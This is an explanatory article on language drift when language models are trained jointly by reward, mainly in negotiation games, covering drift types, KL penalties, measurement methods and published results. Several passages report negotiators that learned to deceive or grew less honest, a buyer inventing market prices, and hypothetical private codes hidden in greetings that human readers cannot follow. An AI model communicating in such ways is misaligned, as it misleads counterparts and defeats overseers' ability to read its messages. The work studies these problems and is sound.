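# Language drift in multi-agent reinforcement learning of large language models

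## What is language drift, and why might jointly trained language models show it?

Language drift happens when training on reward moves a model's messages away from ordinary human language in form, meaning or use. It can arise when two language models learn a task by talking to each other. Suppose two models must divide a book, two hats and three balls by chat. Each has a private list of item values, with hats worth most to one model and balls worth most to the other. After a few messages, each model separately submits its version of the agreed split. If the submissions match, each model earns the value of its share. If they conflict, both earn nothing. The score depends only on the submissions, and no one grades the chat.

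*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced this game, and researchers still train models on it. People who play it write things like "you take the balls and I'll have the hats". Two models trained together over thousands of games may keep writing that way, or they may start using words in a way that settles the split just as well but that nobody else can follow. That is a problem for anyone who has to read the transcripts or bargain with one of the models later.

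### Three forms of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. An invented example from the game with books, hats and balls can illustrate each type.

Structural drift is a decline in grammar and fluency. For example, a model that used to write "I'd like both hats" might start writing "hat hat me me want". The problem is obvious to a reader, who may still be able to guess the meaning.

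Semantic drift changes what words refer to. Suppose two models negotiating over how to split some items have come to use "ball" for a hat. When one says "I'll take the ball," both submit a split in which the speaker gets a hat. The sentence is still good English, so a stranger would wrongly conclude that the speaker gets a ball.

In pragmatic drift, messages keep their grammar and dictionary meaning, but their function in the conversation changes. For example, one model opens with "Hello there" when it values books most and with "Hi" when it values hats most, and its partner has learned to bid accordingly. Because both greetings are ordinary, a person reading the transcript would not suspect that the model had disclosed a private value.

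Many of the changes that reward produces are not drift. A model can learn to bargain harder, or to lie, in ordinary English. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found in *Used Car Salesbots?* that reinforcement learning on bargaining profit made buyers and sellers less honest. That dishonesty is not drift, because a lie about a price works only if the listener takes the words in their usual sense.

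### How joint training works

Joint training updates the models on both sides of a conversation. In each round, the two models play out the same scenario several times, and the conversations differ because the models sample their words at random. A rule or a judge then assigns each side a reward based on the result of each conversation, and the training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the models' weights.

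GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each conversation relative to the others from the same scenario by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one model earned 8, 6, 6 and 0 points in four conversations, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the scores become +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. The update makes the model's words in the first three conversations more likely and its words in the fourth less likely. The next round then starts with both models slightly changed.

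Every word the model wrote in the 8-point conversation gets the same +1, including an odd phrase that had nothing to do with the good deal. Over many conversations this accidental credit should mostly cancel out, but some odd phrases may persist long enough for the partner to start responding to them.

Joint training can take the form of self-play or co-training. In self-play, one model plays every role, so each update changes both speaker and listener. In co-training, two models with separate weights learn while talking to each other. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) co-trained pairs of Qwen models with 4 or 9 billion parameters each. Both models learned from the same conversations, but each had its own reward and was updated only on the words it had written.

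One-sided training, by contrast, freezes the weights of one partner. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained sellers this way, against buyers played by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained either the buyer or the seller alone, and also trained both together. Published labels do not reliably indicate which design a study used. For example, Lewis and colleagues called their method self-play although they froze one of the two copies of the model.

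The difference matters for drift because a frozen partner's way of responding to messages is fixed. A strange message leads to reward only if that partner already happens to respond to it in a useful way. When the partner is learning too, a message that initially means nothing to it can acquire a meaning during training.

### The objective and its KL term

Most current training adds a term that charges the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual objective is

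J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over the texts it might write. One such text is x, in this case the model's messages in a conversation, and r(x) is the reward it earns. E is the average over texts the model produces. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before reinforcement learning; Wang and colleagues gave each role its own. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over the trained model's own texts. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

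In practice, programs estimate the penalty one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If the trained model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.001, the penalty for that word is β times log 500, or about 6.2β.

Without the KL penalty, the objective has no term for language. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that a model which perfectly maximised reward alone would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tied. It would lose the variety of human phrasing even if the reward captured human preferences exactly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the penalty to language models, explicitly relied on it to keep the text sensible and on topic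 while people judged the style.

### Why reward does not protect plain English

There are six ways to pair the words "book", "hat" and "ball" with the three things they name. Only one of the six is English, but two players can communicate perfectly with any of them if both use the same one. A reward that depends only on the final split is identical under all six.

Human data narrows the choice of language but doesn't fully determine it. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, trained 50 small networks on a game of describing and picking out images. The networks imitated the same 10,000 examples and differed only in their random starting weights. They often matched the same description to different images, and they did slightly better with their own partners than with other networks.

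Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved a matching result for a single model that reasons in text before it answers. They studied RLVR, reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule checks the final answer. Because the rule doesn't check the reasoning, the reasoning can move any distance from human language without lowering the expected reward. They also proved that supervised training on fixed examples puts a finite limit on that distance. A chat before a deal is much like reasoning before an answer, except that another model has to understand the chat.

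However, equal rewards for English and a private code are not enough to cause drift. Two pretrained models both start with English, and if only one begins to call hats "balls", their submissions stop matching and both lose points. For the models to leave English, something has to make a private code work better.

Jointly trained agents could drift from plain English because a code is more reliable. Suppose plain English leads to matching submissions in 90% of games and a clipped code does so in 95%. For a share worth 6 points, the average reward is 5.4 with English and 5.7 with the code, so training will favour the code. Agents could also drift toward shorter messages if length is penalised. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* gave sellers a small penalty for prolonging an episode. Such penalties can also determine which code agents settle on. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for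 Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), separately trained agents could coordinate at their first meeting because messages carried a penalty and some intentions were more common than others.

The KL term determines how much extra reward a private code must earn to displace English. Korbak and colleagues showed that the model that maximises the full objective gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Two texts with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, which favours English. If a code earns 0.3 points more than English, its probability relative to English is multiplied by exp(0.3/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 20, so a phrasing that was one in a million stays rare. With β at 0.02, it is more than three million, and the same phrasing becomes the usual one. The formula treats the reward for each text as fixed,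 but in joint training the reward for a private code rises as the partner learns to read it.

### Drift in small networks, 2017 to 2020

Researchers first observed language drift in recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and were tiny by present standards. Lewis and colleagues trained one to imitate 5,808 negotiations between crowdworkers, then rewarded it for its score when negotiating with a copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the language diverged from human English, though they did not report by how much. They therefore froze the partner and made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

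Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, still rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human-written messages. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that this might reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse language. The version that also planned ahead, by simulating the rest of the conversation, did show what looks like pragmatic drift. It would open with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners.

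Press coverage focused on the bots whose language had drifted. Procurious' *Facebook AI Research Team Shuts Down Negotiating Robots* quoted a line beginning "balls have a ball to me", in which "to me" appears seven times. It also quoted Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, as saying that agents "invent codewords for themselves". The article concluded that the bots had found a more efficient way to communicate, but such a repetitive line is weak evidence of efficiency.

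Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift in a translation game. One network translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When they trained both networks, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, but the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. When they froze the first network and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37, so joint training added only about two points to the German score while lowering the English score by nearly fifteen.

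The messages showed two of the three forms of drift. One message ended in "table table table table table table". One trained pair of networks used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where a human translator had written "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The new language was not shorter, either. The game did not penalize length, and the first network repeated itself so much that the experimenters had to cap the length of its messages.

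Lazaridou and colleagues then tested how well people understood such messages. A speaker network described one of two similar pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one. Before any reward training, human listeners chose correctly 78% of the time. After joint training without a KL penalty, the listener trained with the speaker chose correctly 82% of the time, but people did so only 62% of the time. One of the speaker's descriptions read "it is camping camping". With the penalty, the trained listener was correct 79% of the time and people 69%. When the researchers retrained that speaker against a frozen listener, human success rose to 75%, though one of the three other speakers they retrained did slightly worse with people than before.

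In a further experiment they ruled out bad grammar and false descriptions by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture. Even so, once both sides' image-processing networks were learning, the partner succeeded 96% of the time and people only 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, yet the partner picked correctly. The two networks had apparently come to treat the sentence as a sign of something else, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image.

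Mixing human text into training, as Lewis and colleagues had done, does not reliably prevent drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, tried it in the translation game with both networks learning. The English held up for about 150,000 training steps and then collapsed. Giving the human text more weight delayed the collapse but lowered the task score.

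### Two expectations for large models

These networks had nothing like the pretraining of a modern language model, and how much of their behaviour carries over is an open question. On one view, pretraining limits drift because a large model has learned from many people's writing and its partner understands ordinary English from the first round, so an invented code would offer little improvement. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal against itself and found that its scores rose with people as well as with itself. They suggested that better language models might withstand the ill effects of self-play, and that a model trained on so many writers may behave more like a population of partners than like one. They also suggested that ten rounds of training may have been too few for the model to overfit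 to itself.

The opposite view is that stronger optimisation leads models to drift in new ways. A capable listener can understand messages that a small network could not, so a speaker loses less by departing from normal usage. Sullivan and Koller cite work in which language models that were only prompted to compress a text produced versions that models could still read but people could not. They also proved that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. On this view, a model of any size will eventually have a reason to drift if it is trained hard enough to maximise reward.

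The theorem is less worrying than it sounds because it concerns the best possible model under each limit, not the one that training reaches. In the translation game, rewarding the first network for plausible English that also matched a picture raised the German score to 28.08, higher than under unconstrained drift, and brought the English score back to 24.75. Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift also covers the final answers, so a model that merely becomes surer of the right answer than people are has drifted by their measure. They leave open how much drift a given gain in reward requires. If a pretrained model can already nearly do the task, the drift may be too small to notice.

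## How can one tell that a model's messages have drifted?

Researchers look for language drift by comparing a model's messages before and after training. They use several measures because each one detects some kinds of drift and misses others. An invented example of two negotiators, in which we know exactly how the messages drifted, helps show what each measure can detect.

### Two agents that swap "hat" and "ball"

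Agents A and B must divide a book, two hats and three balls. A gets 3 points for each hat and 1 for each other item. B gets 3 points for each ball, 1 for the book and nothing for hats. In ordinary English, A would write "I'll take the book and the hats, and you can have the balls." But during joint training, both agents came to use "hat" for a ball and "ball" for a hat, so A writes "I'll take the book and the balls, and you can have the hats." Both submit the split A intended, which earns A 7 points and B 9.

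Now a newcomer who uses ordinary English takes B's place. It reads the message as an offer of the hats, which are worthless to it. If the newcomer accepts, both players claim the hats and score zero. If it asks for the balls instead, A takes this as a request for the hats. If A agrees, it claims the balls, so both players claim the same items and again score zero. The swap does no harm when a player asks for one hat and one ball, or for all the hats and all the balls, because exchanging the two words leaves those requests the same.

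Suppose a completed deal is worth 14 points on average to the two players together. Before training, A reaches a deal in 90% of games, whether it plays with B or a newcomer, for an average joint score of 12.6. After training, A reaches a deal in 95% of games with B and 10% with newcomers, so the average joint scores are 13.3 and 1.4.

Reward training can produce such a swap. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a game in which an instructor sends "push red" or "push blue" and an executor presses a button. Each agent has one adjustable number, its probability of using the messages in their English sense. When the agents are trained together, they end up with the meanings reversed whenever their starting probabilities add up to less than 1. An executor that starts at 0.6 can therefore learn the wrong meanings from an instructor that starts at 0.3.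 If both start at 0.95, as one might expect of pretrained models using common words, training reinforces the English meanings instead.

### Counting words

Message length and the number of distinct words are the easiest measures to compute. They can reveal structural drift, such as one word repeated up to the length limit, but not the swap, because A's messages are as long as before and use the same vocabulary.

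Even for structural drift, different measures of vocabulary can give conflicting results. In the translation game of Lee and colleagues, joint training raised the number of distinct English tokens across a set of sentences from 2,867 to 3,197, but the number of distinct tokens per sentence fell from 12.0 to 9.2 because the network repeated itself.

N-gram entropy measures how varied a model's phrasing is. One counts every sequence of n words, converts the counts to proportions p, and computes −Σ p log₂ p. A model that starts half its chats with "I want" and half with "Could I" has one bit of entropy in its openings, and one that always opens the same way has none. Entropy depends on how often sequences occur, not on what they refer to, so consistently swapping two words does not change it.

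### Probability under a frozen model

A frozen language model can score how ordinary a message looks. For a message of T tokens w₁ … w_T, the average log-probability per token is

L = (1/T) · Σₜ log p₀(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where p₀ is the probability that the frozen model gives each token after the ones before it. Dividing by T keeps long messages from scoring badly just for being long.

This measure is good at detecting structural drift. Lazaridou and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of the words in a message without dividing by its length. The sum was about −9 for messages from their captioning network before reward training and −442 after joint training without a KL penalty.

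Swapping the two nouns barely changes the message's average log-probability per token under the frozen model. Suppose A's original message has 15 tokens and an average of −2.00. If the frozen model gives the two nouns probabilities of 0.30 and 0.50 in the original order and 0.25 and 0.45 in the swapped order, the average falls only to −2.02.

Fluency can improve as meaning gets worse. Lee and colleagues gave the example of an agent that says "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. They rewarded one network for plausible English and another for both plausible English and matching a picture. The first network's messages were slightly more probable but further from the human translations. It also overused quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from. A high probability score is therefore weak evidence of good English if the same kind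 of score was part of the reward.

Giving the frozen model more context makes it sensitive to meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues measured semantic drift with a model that was also given the picture being described. In the negotiation, the frozen model could be given the values of A's items. If that makes each swapped noun ten times less likely than the correct one, the average falls from −2.00 to −2.31. A bluff would cause a similar fall, though, because a negotiator who pretends to want the balls also writes something unlikely given its private values.

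KL divergence from the reference model measures any change in the probabilities of messages, including useful changes. It also grows when a model becomes more predictable. If a model used to choose evenly among ten ordinary sentences and now always writes the same one, its KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, even though that sentence is as ordinary as before. A large value shows that the model has changed, but not whether people would find its messages harder to understand.

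Sullivan and Koller define drift as the divergence in the other direction, from human language to the trained model. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has the full distribution of human language. But one can estimate its changes during training from how well the model predicts a sample of human-written messages, which Lewis and colleagues measured with perplexity. Lu and colleagues reported this alongside the probability of the model's own messages under a frozen model. If a negotiator always used one polite, ordinary sentence, its messages would have high probability under the frozen model, but it would predict human messages badly.

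### Checking words against the game

Checking messages against the facts of the game tests their meaning more directly. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to find messages that misstated the player's values or proposed impossible splits, and final submissions that contradicted the discussion. GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' own on 92 of 100 messages. Over ten rounds of self-play, the share of inconsistent messages fell from 27% to 6% when each copy of the model was rewarded for its own points, and from 24% to 4% when both were rewarded for their combined points.

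This check would detect the swap, since A writes that it will take the balls and then claims the hats. The low rates after training are therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 had not swapped its words in this way. However, the check cannot distinguish a changed meaning from a lie, and it would miss a private code hidden in greetings.

If the correct word for everything is known, researchers can score language and task success separately. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) does this in a game where a speaker describes an object's five properties in five words and a listener reconstructs the object. The language score is the share of words that are correct, and the task score is the share of properties the listener gets right. Both started at about 65%. After joint training, the task score was higher than the language score, so the listener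 must have been getting some properties right from the wrong words.

Jacob and colleagues applied a similar test to a strategy game in which a jointly trained instructor and executor build an army. They sampled instructions to build a particular unit and tabulated which unit the executor built. The meaning of "swordman" shifted most, towards the spearman, which is a slightly stronger unit. Misreading the instruction helped to win the game, so the reward reinforced the new meaning.

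### Outside readers and new partners

One can test for drift by checking whether an outside reader, who took no part in the training, still understands the messages. The reader sees the chat and predicts the split, or picks the picture being described. Sullivan and Koller used a version of this test in which other models guess an answer from part of the reasoning. A reader would fail on A's swapped messages, but the test might miss pragmatic drift if the rest of the chat makes the split obvious. It helps to compare the reader with the trained partner on the same messages, because a partner that does better may be picking up something the reader cannot see.

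Human readers are the best test for drift, but they are expensive. Lazaridou and colleagues gave the speakers' messages to both people and a frozen network trained on human captions. With messages from the speaker trained without a KL penalty, the network picked the right picture 63% of the time and people 62%. With messages from the speaker trained with the penalty, the network scored 77% and people 69%, so the network overestimated how clear those messages were to people.

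The partner gap measures what happens when someone else takes the training partner's place:

G = S(π, ρ) − (1/K) · Σₖ S(π, hₖ)

Here S is the average score, π is the trained model, ρ is its training partner, and h₁ … h_K are K held-out partners. For A, the gap is 13.3 − 1.4 = 11.9 points, up from zero before training. Any form of drift that confuses held-out partners can widen the gap.

Held-out partners are often agents from other runs of the same training method, and testing with them is known as cross-play. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, described it as an easy stand-in for testing coordination with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) questions whether changing only the random seed makes the test hard enough, and also pairs agents from different implementations of the same algorithm. Cross-play could also miss language drift, because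 two runs from the same pretrained model could drift in the same direction and understand each other while people understand neither.

### When the measures mislead

Shorter messages may be better ones. When Liao and colleagues rewarded each copy of the model for its own points, the dialogues became shorter and less varied, but scores with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. They suggested that long arguments tended to go wrong and end without a deal, so training filtered them out. Longer messages can contain useful information or padding. When the researchers rewarded both copies for their combined points, the dialogues grew longer as the models shared more about their values, but people sometimes missed a deal because they didn't finish reading a long message.

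A model's wording can also change because its strategy has changed. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), reinforcement learning on price haggling raised the share of messages with phrases like "final offer" and "firm limit" to 13.3%. Word counts and KL divergence would show this change, even though the phrases keep their usual meaning.

A partner gap can arise without any words. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn through self-play to swerve left or right when they meet. Robots from separate training runs would crash half the time. Wang and colleagues proved that the gap is positive exactly when the conversations that earn the most with the training partner are unusually unlikely with held-out partners. The words, the bargaining tactics or the order of turns could make those conversations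 unlikely. Their co-trained negotiators agreed in 97.4% of games with each other but in only about 71% with copies of themselves, and one cannot tell from the gap alone which of these factors was responsible.

Liao and colleagues found a clear case in a zero-sum version of the game. The model learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. When two copies of the model played each other, their submissions still matched, but in preliminary tests about 95% of games with people ended without a deal. Even perfectly clear messages would not have prevented the misunderstanding, because it was in how the model filled in the final form.

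The newcomer's skill also affects the result. Jacob and colleagues' executor won 65.7% of games with the instructor it had trained with and 48.4% with one trained only to imitate people. Some of that drop probably reflects worse advice, because the imitating instructor won only 30.3% of games with an executor that was also trained only to imitate people.

The gap between a model's score with itself and its score with people can rise even while people understand the model better. Liao and colleagues trained a model with a reward for the total. Before training, it scored 0.7 with itself and 4.6 with people, who could steer it away from mistakes. After training, it scored 12.1 with itself and 11.6 with people. Subtracting the score with people from the score with itself, the gap rose from −3.9 to +0.5, although the score with people more than doubled.

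Finally, a judge model may share the drifted style and rate it as clear. Sullivan and Koller averaged the results from three reader models because any of them might have drifted, but they were unlikely to have drifted in the same way. This reduces the risk, but models trained on similar data and rewards may still share habits, so a sample of human judgements is the best safeguard.

### Separating drift from learning the task

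A rise in task score does not show that drift was needed to achieve it. When Lu and colleagues ran the translation game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Their method raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

At a minimum, a study should measure four things on the same scenarios before and after training: the task score with the training partner and with held-out partners, the messages' log-probability per token under a frozen model that had no part in the reward, how well people understand the messages, and whether rewording them changes the result. It should repeat the training with several random seeds, since drift varied considerably between seeds in *Know your audience* (2022). Comparing versions of the model with equal task scores, as Sullivan and Koller did, also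 helps separate changes in language from changes in skill.

If the score rises and people understand the messages as well as before, the model has probably just learned the task. If people understand less but the training partner does as well as before, the language has drifted, and the log-probability helps to show whether the grammar has worsened. If only the score with held-out partners falls, the cause is more likely to be strategy or turn-taking than drift.

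Rewording a message tests whether the partner is responding to the choice of words rather than their ordinary meaning. If "Hello there" and "Hi" carry a private code, exchanging them should change the partner's bids even though they mean the same thing. For A, one could swap "hat" and "ball" back in every message between it and a newcomer. If those two words are the only cause of the low joint score, it should rise from 1.4 to about 13.3.

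## How does the language of negotiators change when they are trained on reward?

Reward training makes negotiators bargain harder, and it changes how long, how polite and how truthful their messages are. The published transcripts are still in ordinary English. However, few negotiation studies have measured wording closely, and several trained only one side, which makes a private language less likely to develop. The clearest problems appeared in an early experiment in which two copies of GPT-3.5 learned together.

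### Ten rounds of self-play with GPT-3.5

Liao and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it was the most capable model that the public could fine-tune at the time. They gave two copies the rules of Deal or No Deal but no sample dialogues, because in early trials the models had closely imitated the bargaining style of any samples.

The researchers trained the model with filtered behaviour cloning, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate its own best conversations. In each of ten rounds, they ran 500 games, saved every game from both players' points of view, and fine-tuned the model on the records that scored above the round's average. They did not use a KL penalty. This method can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes, so a private code would first have to appear by chance in high-scoring games.

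The game used three versions of the reward, which made it more or less competitive. A player's reward is X + λY, where X is what the player's share is worth to it and Y is what the partner's share is worth to the partner. When λ is 0, players earn only their own points, and the game is semi-competitive because both still need a deal. When λ is 1, the game is cooperative, and when λ is −1, it is strictly competitive. If a deal is worth 7 points to one player and 9 to the other, the first player's reward is 7 when λ is 0, 16 when λ is 1, and −2 when λ is −1.

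Self-play scores rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in the semi-competitive game and from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative one, where the best possible averages are 7.5 and 15. GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 without training on the games. Most of the improvement came from finishing games properly. Before training, the copies reached a deal in only 6.8% of games, partly because they lost track of which items were on the table. After ten rounds of training, they reached a deal in 96.4% of semi-competitive games and 91.0% of cooperative ones.

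Training made dialogues shorter in the semi-competitive game and much longer in the cooperative one. Vocabulary shrank and n-gram entropy fell in the semi-competitive game, while in the cooperative game vocabulary held steady or grew and entropy stayed roughly constant. Liao and colleagues often saw the cooperative models list their exact item values, and suggest that partners with a shared reward gain by telling each other everything. Messages became more accurate in both games, with the share of inconsistent ones falling from 27% to 6% and from 24% to 4%. By contrast, the negotiators in a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues learned to deceive.

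### Gains that people did not share

Crowdworkers played 1,175 games against the models. Training raised the share of games that ended in a deal from 13.3% to 76.5% in the semi-competitive game and from 32.7% to 64.0% in the cooperative one. Almost all of the improvement with people came from these extra deals. In semi-competitive games with people, the correlation between training round and score was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 among those that ended in a deal. In self-play, counting only games that ended in a deal lowered the correlation just from 0.44 to 0.34, so the models learned to get somewhat better deals from copies of themselves but not from people.

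The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to decline before the tenth round. The decline appears substantial, since a perfect split is worth 15 points on average and a model that reaches a deal in 64.0% of typical games can score at most about 9.6. Copies of the same model still reached a deal with each other 91.0% of the time. Some negotiations failed because people did not read long messages to the end, but Liao and colleagues say human error does not explain the whole difference.

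A similar decline appeared in a variant of the experiment. Before self-play, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on semi-competitive games that GPT-4 had played with itself. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, the score with people dropped from 5.8 to 3.6, while the self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. When they started from 300 human games instead, the score with people fell only from 5.7 to 5.5. A private convention would produce this pattern, and human data might delay its emergence. But a single drop in a single run could also be chance, and the researchers do not report tracing it to anything in the messages.

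### A convention that only the copies followed

In the strictly competitive game, the model entered its partner's share instead of its own, as described earlier. When two copies of the model both did this, their submissions still matched, but games with people almost always failed.

In strictly competitive games, agreement between copies of the model rose over the rounds, but the model did not improve in 100 games per round against GPT-4. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of successful games. So few games earned a positive score that they also kept those that ended in a deal worth zero. In such a small training set, a handful of accidental matches can make up much of the data.

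This resembles the swap of "hat" and "ball", since the reward is the same whether both players follow the rule or both reverse it. The model adopted the reversed rule despite being pretrained on plenty of English, which shows that pretraining alone does not prevent arbitrary conventions. However, the partner never reads the submission, so no word in the chat had to change its meaning, and this is better called a private convention than language drift.

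### Firmer and politer messages

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes in more detail how wording changes. It presents SocialRL, a method for training a 4-billion-parameter model to bargain on a user's behalf. The bargaining covers six domains: Deal or No Deal, the division of camping supplies (CaSiNo), haggling over second-hand goods (Craigslist), a simulated marketplace, job contracts and meeting times. The reward depends only on the final outcome. SocialRL uses PPO, which compares each result with a second network's prediction rather than a group average.

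The researchers trained one model per domain. Their software can connect each model to remote models, scripted opponents or people, but they do not say which opponents they used in training. It seems that only one side was learning in each negotiation, though the opponents may have been learning too.

In Craigslist and the marketplace, the model learned to imitate example negotiations before reinforcement learning began. Before any of this training, the Craigslist buyer revealed its own target price in 52.7% of its messages and mentioned market prices in 3.7%. After imitation alone, the figures were 1.0% and 29.6%. The share of games in which the buyer opened below its target rose from 3% to 71% with imitation, and then to 78% with reinforcement learning. Most of the new haggling language therefore came from the examples. Reinforcement learning mainly made the buyer concede more slowly and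 announce its limits more often.

Reinforcement learning could not have started the change by itself. Applying it directly to the untrained model in the Craigslist negotiations brought no improvement, because the model almost never tried a low opening offer and so never earned a reward for one. Reinforcement learning alone would have the same difficulty producing an unfamiliar code, which the model would also almost never try.

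Some of the market comparisons were false. The game gives no information about the prices of similar goods, so a buyer who cites such prices must be making them up.

The researchers also counted courteous phrases and phrases of firm commitment, such as "non-negotiable". The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each.

| Domain | Polite: untrained | Polite: imitation only | Polite: final model | Firm: untrained | Firm: imitation only | Firm: final model |
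|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 16 | 10 | 59 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Deal or No Deal | 8 | 15 | 36 | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Craigslist | 53 | 15 | 51 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Job contracts | 35 | 12 | 40 | 2 | 7 | 43 |

In CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, reinforcement learning started from the untrained model, and the imitation-only model was a separate comparison. The rise in politeness from 16% to 59% in CaSiNo is therefore an effect of reward. The rise in firm language from 2% to 43% in job contracts is harder to attribute, because the researchers describe that model in their method as trained by reinforcement learning alone but label it in their table as trained by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

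The results do not show that reward generally makes language firmer. In Deal or No Deal, firm phrases were as rare after reinforcement learning as before. They became more common in job contracts, but the negotiators also changed strategy. Outright rejections rose from at most 3% of actions to about 20%, and a negotiator needs more words of refusal when it rejects more offers.

The rise in politeness is more puzzling, because the reward does not directly measure politeness. Perhaps a courteous refusal keeps the other side talking, or perhaps polite phrases happened to appear in successful conversations and were reinforced along with the rest of the text. Replaying the negotiations with the courtesies removed would help distinguish these explanations.

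Keyword counts are also rough measures. Firm language appears in 13.3% of the final Craigslist buyer's messages by one count and 23% by another. The researchers say that trained models deliberated less in private and sent longer messages to their opponents, but they give no figures for either change. If the messages did become longer and more informative, the language would have moved away from a terse private code.

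### A buyer that learned to open low

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked one buyer's behaviour throughout training. The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the seller was a frozen copy of the same model. They trained the buyer with GRPO on 512 negotiations per update and used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the buyer's English close to where it started, although the frozen seller still had to respond usefully to it.

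If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the buyer's reward is

r = (B − P) / |B − C|

with a range from −1 to 1. The absolute value matters when the budget is below the cost, because any deal then earns a negative reward and the buyer does best by walking away. In one test, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer paid the full $56 and earned 0. The trained one paid $30, for a reward of about 0.79.

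The buyer's strategy went through four phases. In the first 12 updates, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. Until about update 20, its offers were so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and more negotiations ended in a deal. From update 30 to 60, it lowered its offers again, but this time about 90% of feasible negotiations ended in a deal.

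Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to more persuasive language, but the evidence is thin. Every message came with a separate line that stated the offer in a fixed format, so the seller could have responded to a better sequence of prices and ignored the words. One could test the explanation by keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing its messages with the untrained model's.

The transcript from the cologne test is easy to read. The trained buyer opens with "Can you sell it for $10? I'm really tight on budget." The buyer's instructions contain a similar sample line about an apple, which also offers $10 and mentions a tight budget. Training may have favoured a phrase that was already in the prompt. One transcript is not enough to tell how often the buyer reused the phrase, but such repetition would make the messages less varied without making them harder to understand.

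Testing the buyer with a new seller provides better evidence that it had not come to rely on a private understanding with the seller from training. Against the seller from training, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.77 and the untrained one 0.01. Against GPT-5.4, which neither buyer had negotiated with before, the trained buyer earned 0.41 and the untrained one −0.27. Both earned less against the new seller, but the trained buyer's advantage shrank only from 0.75 to 0.68, so most of what it had learned still worked.

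### Honest messages, greedy requests

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained both players in Trust-and-Split, a game in which messages ought to matter. The players divide ten coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then requests a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. After each round, the game reveals both hands.

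The players earn the most together, 100 points, if they report their hands honestly and the winner takes all ten coins. If both request all ten, each gets five and the total is only 55. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play with GRPO, a small KL penalty (β of 0.001) and a reward for each player's own points. All of them ended up close to the greedy result, because the players still reported their hands honestly but then each asked for all the coins.

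Once both players always request ten coins, no message can change the outcome, so the players are rewarded neither for lying nor for keeping their messages clear. The honest English may have survived from pretraining only because the reward did not favor changing it. The honest messages are therefore weak evidence that the language was stable.

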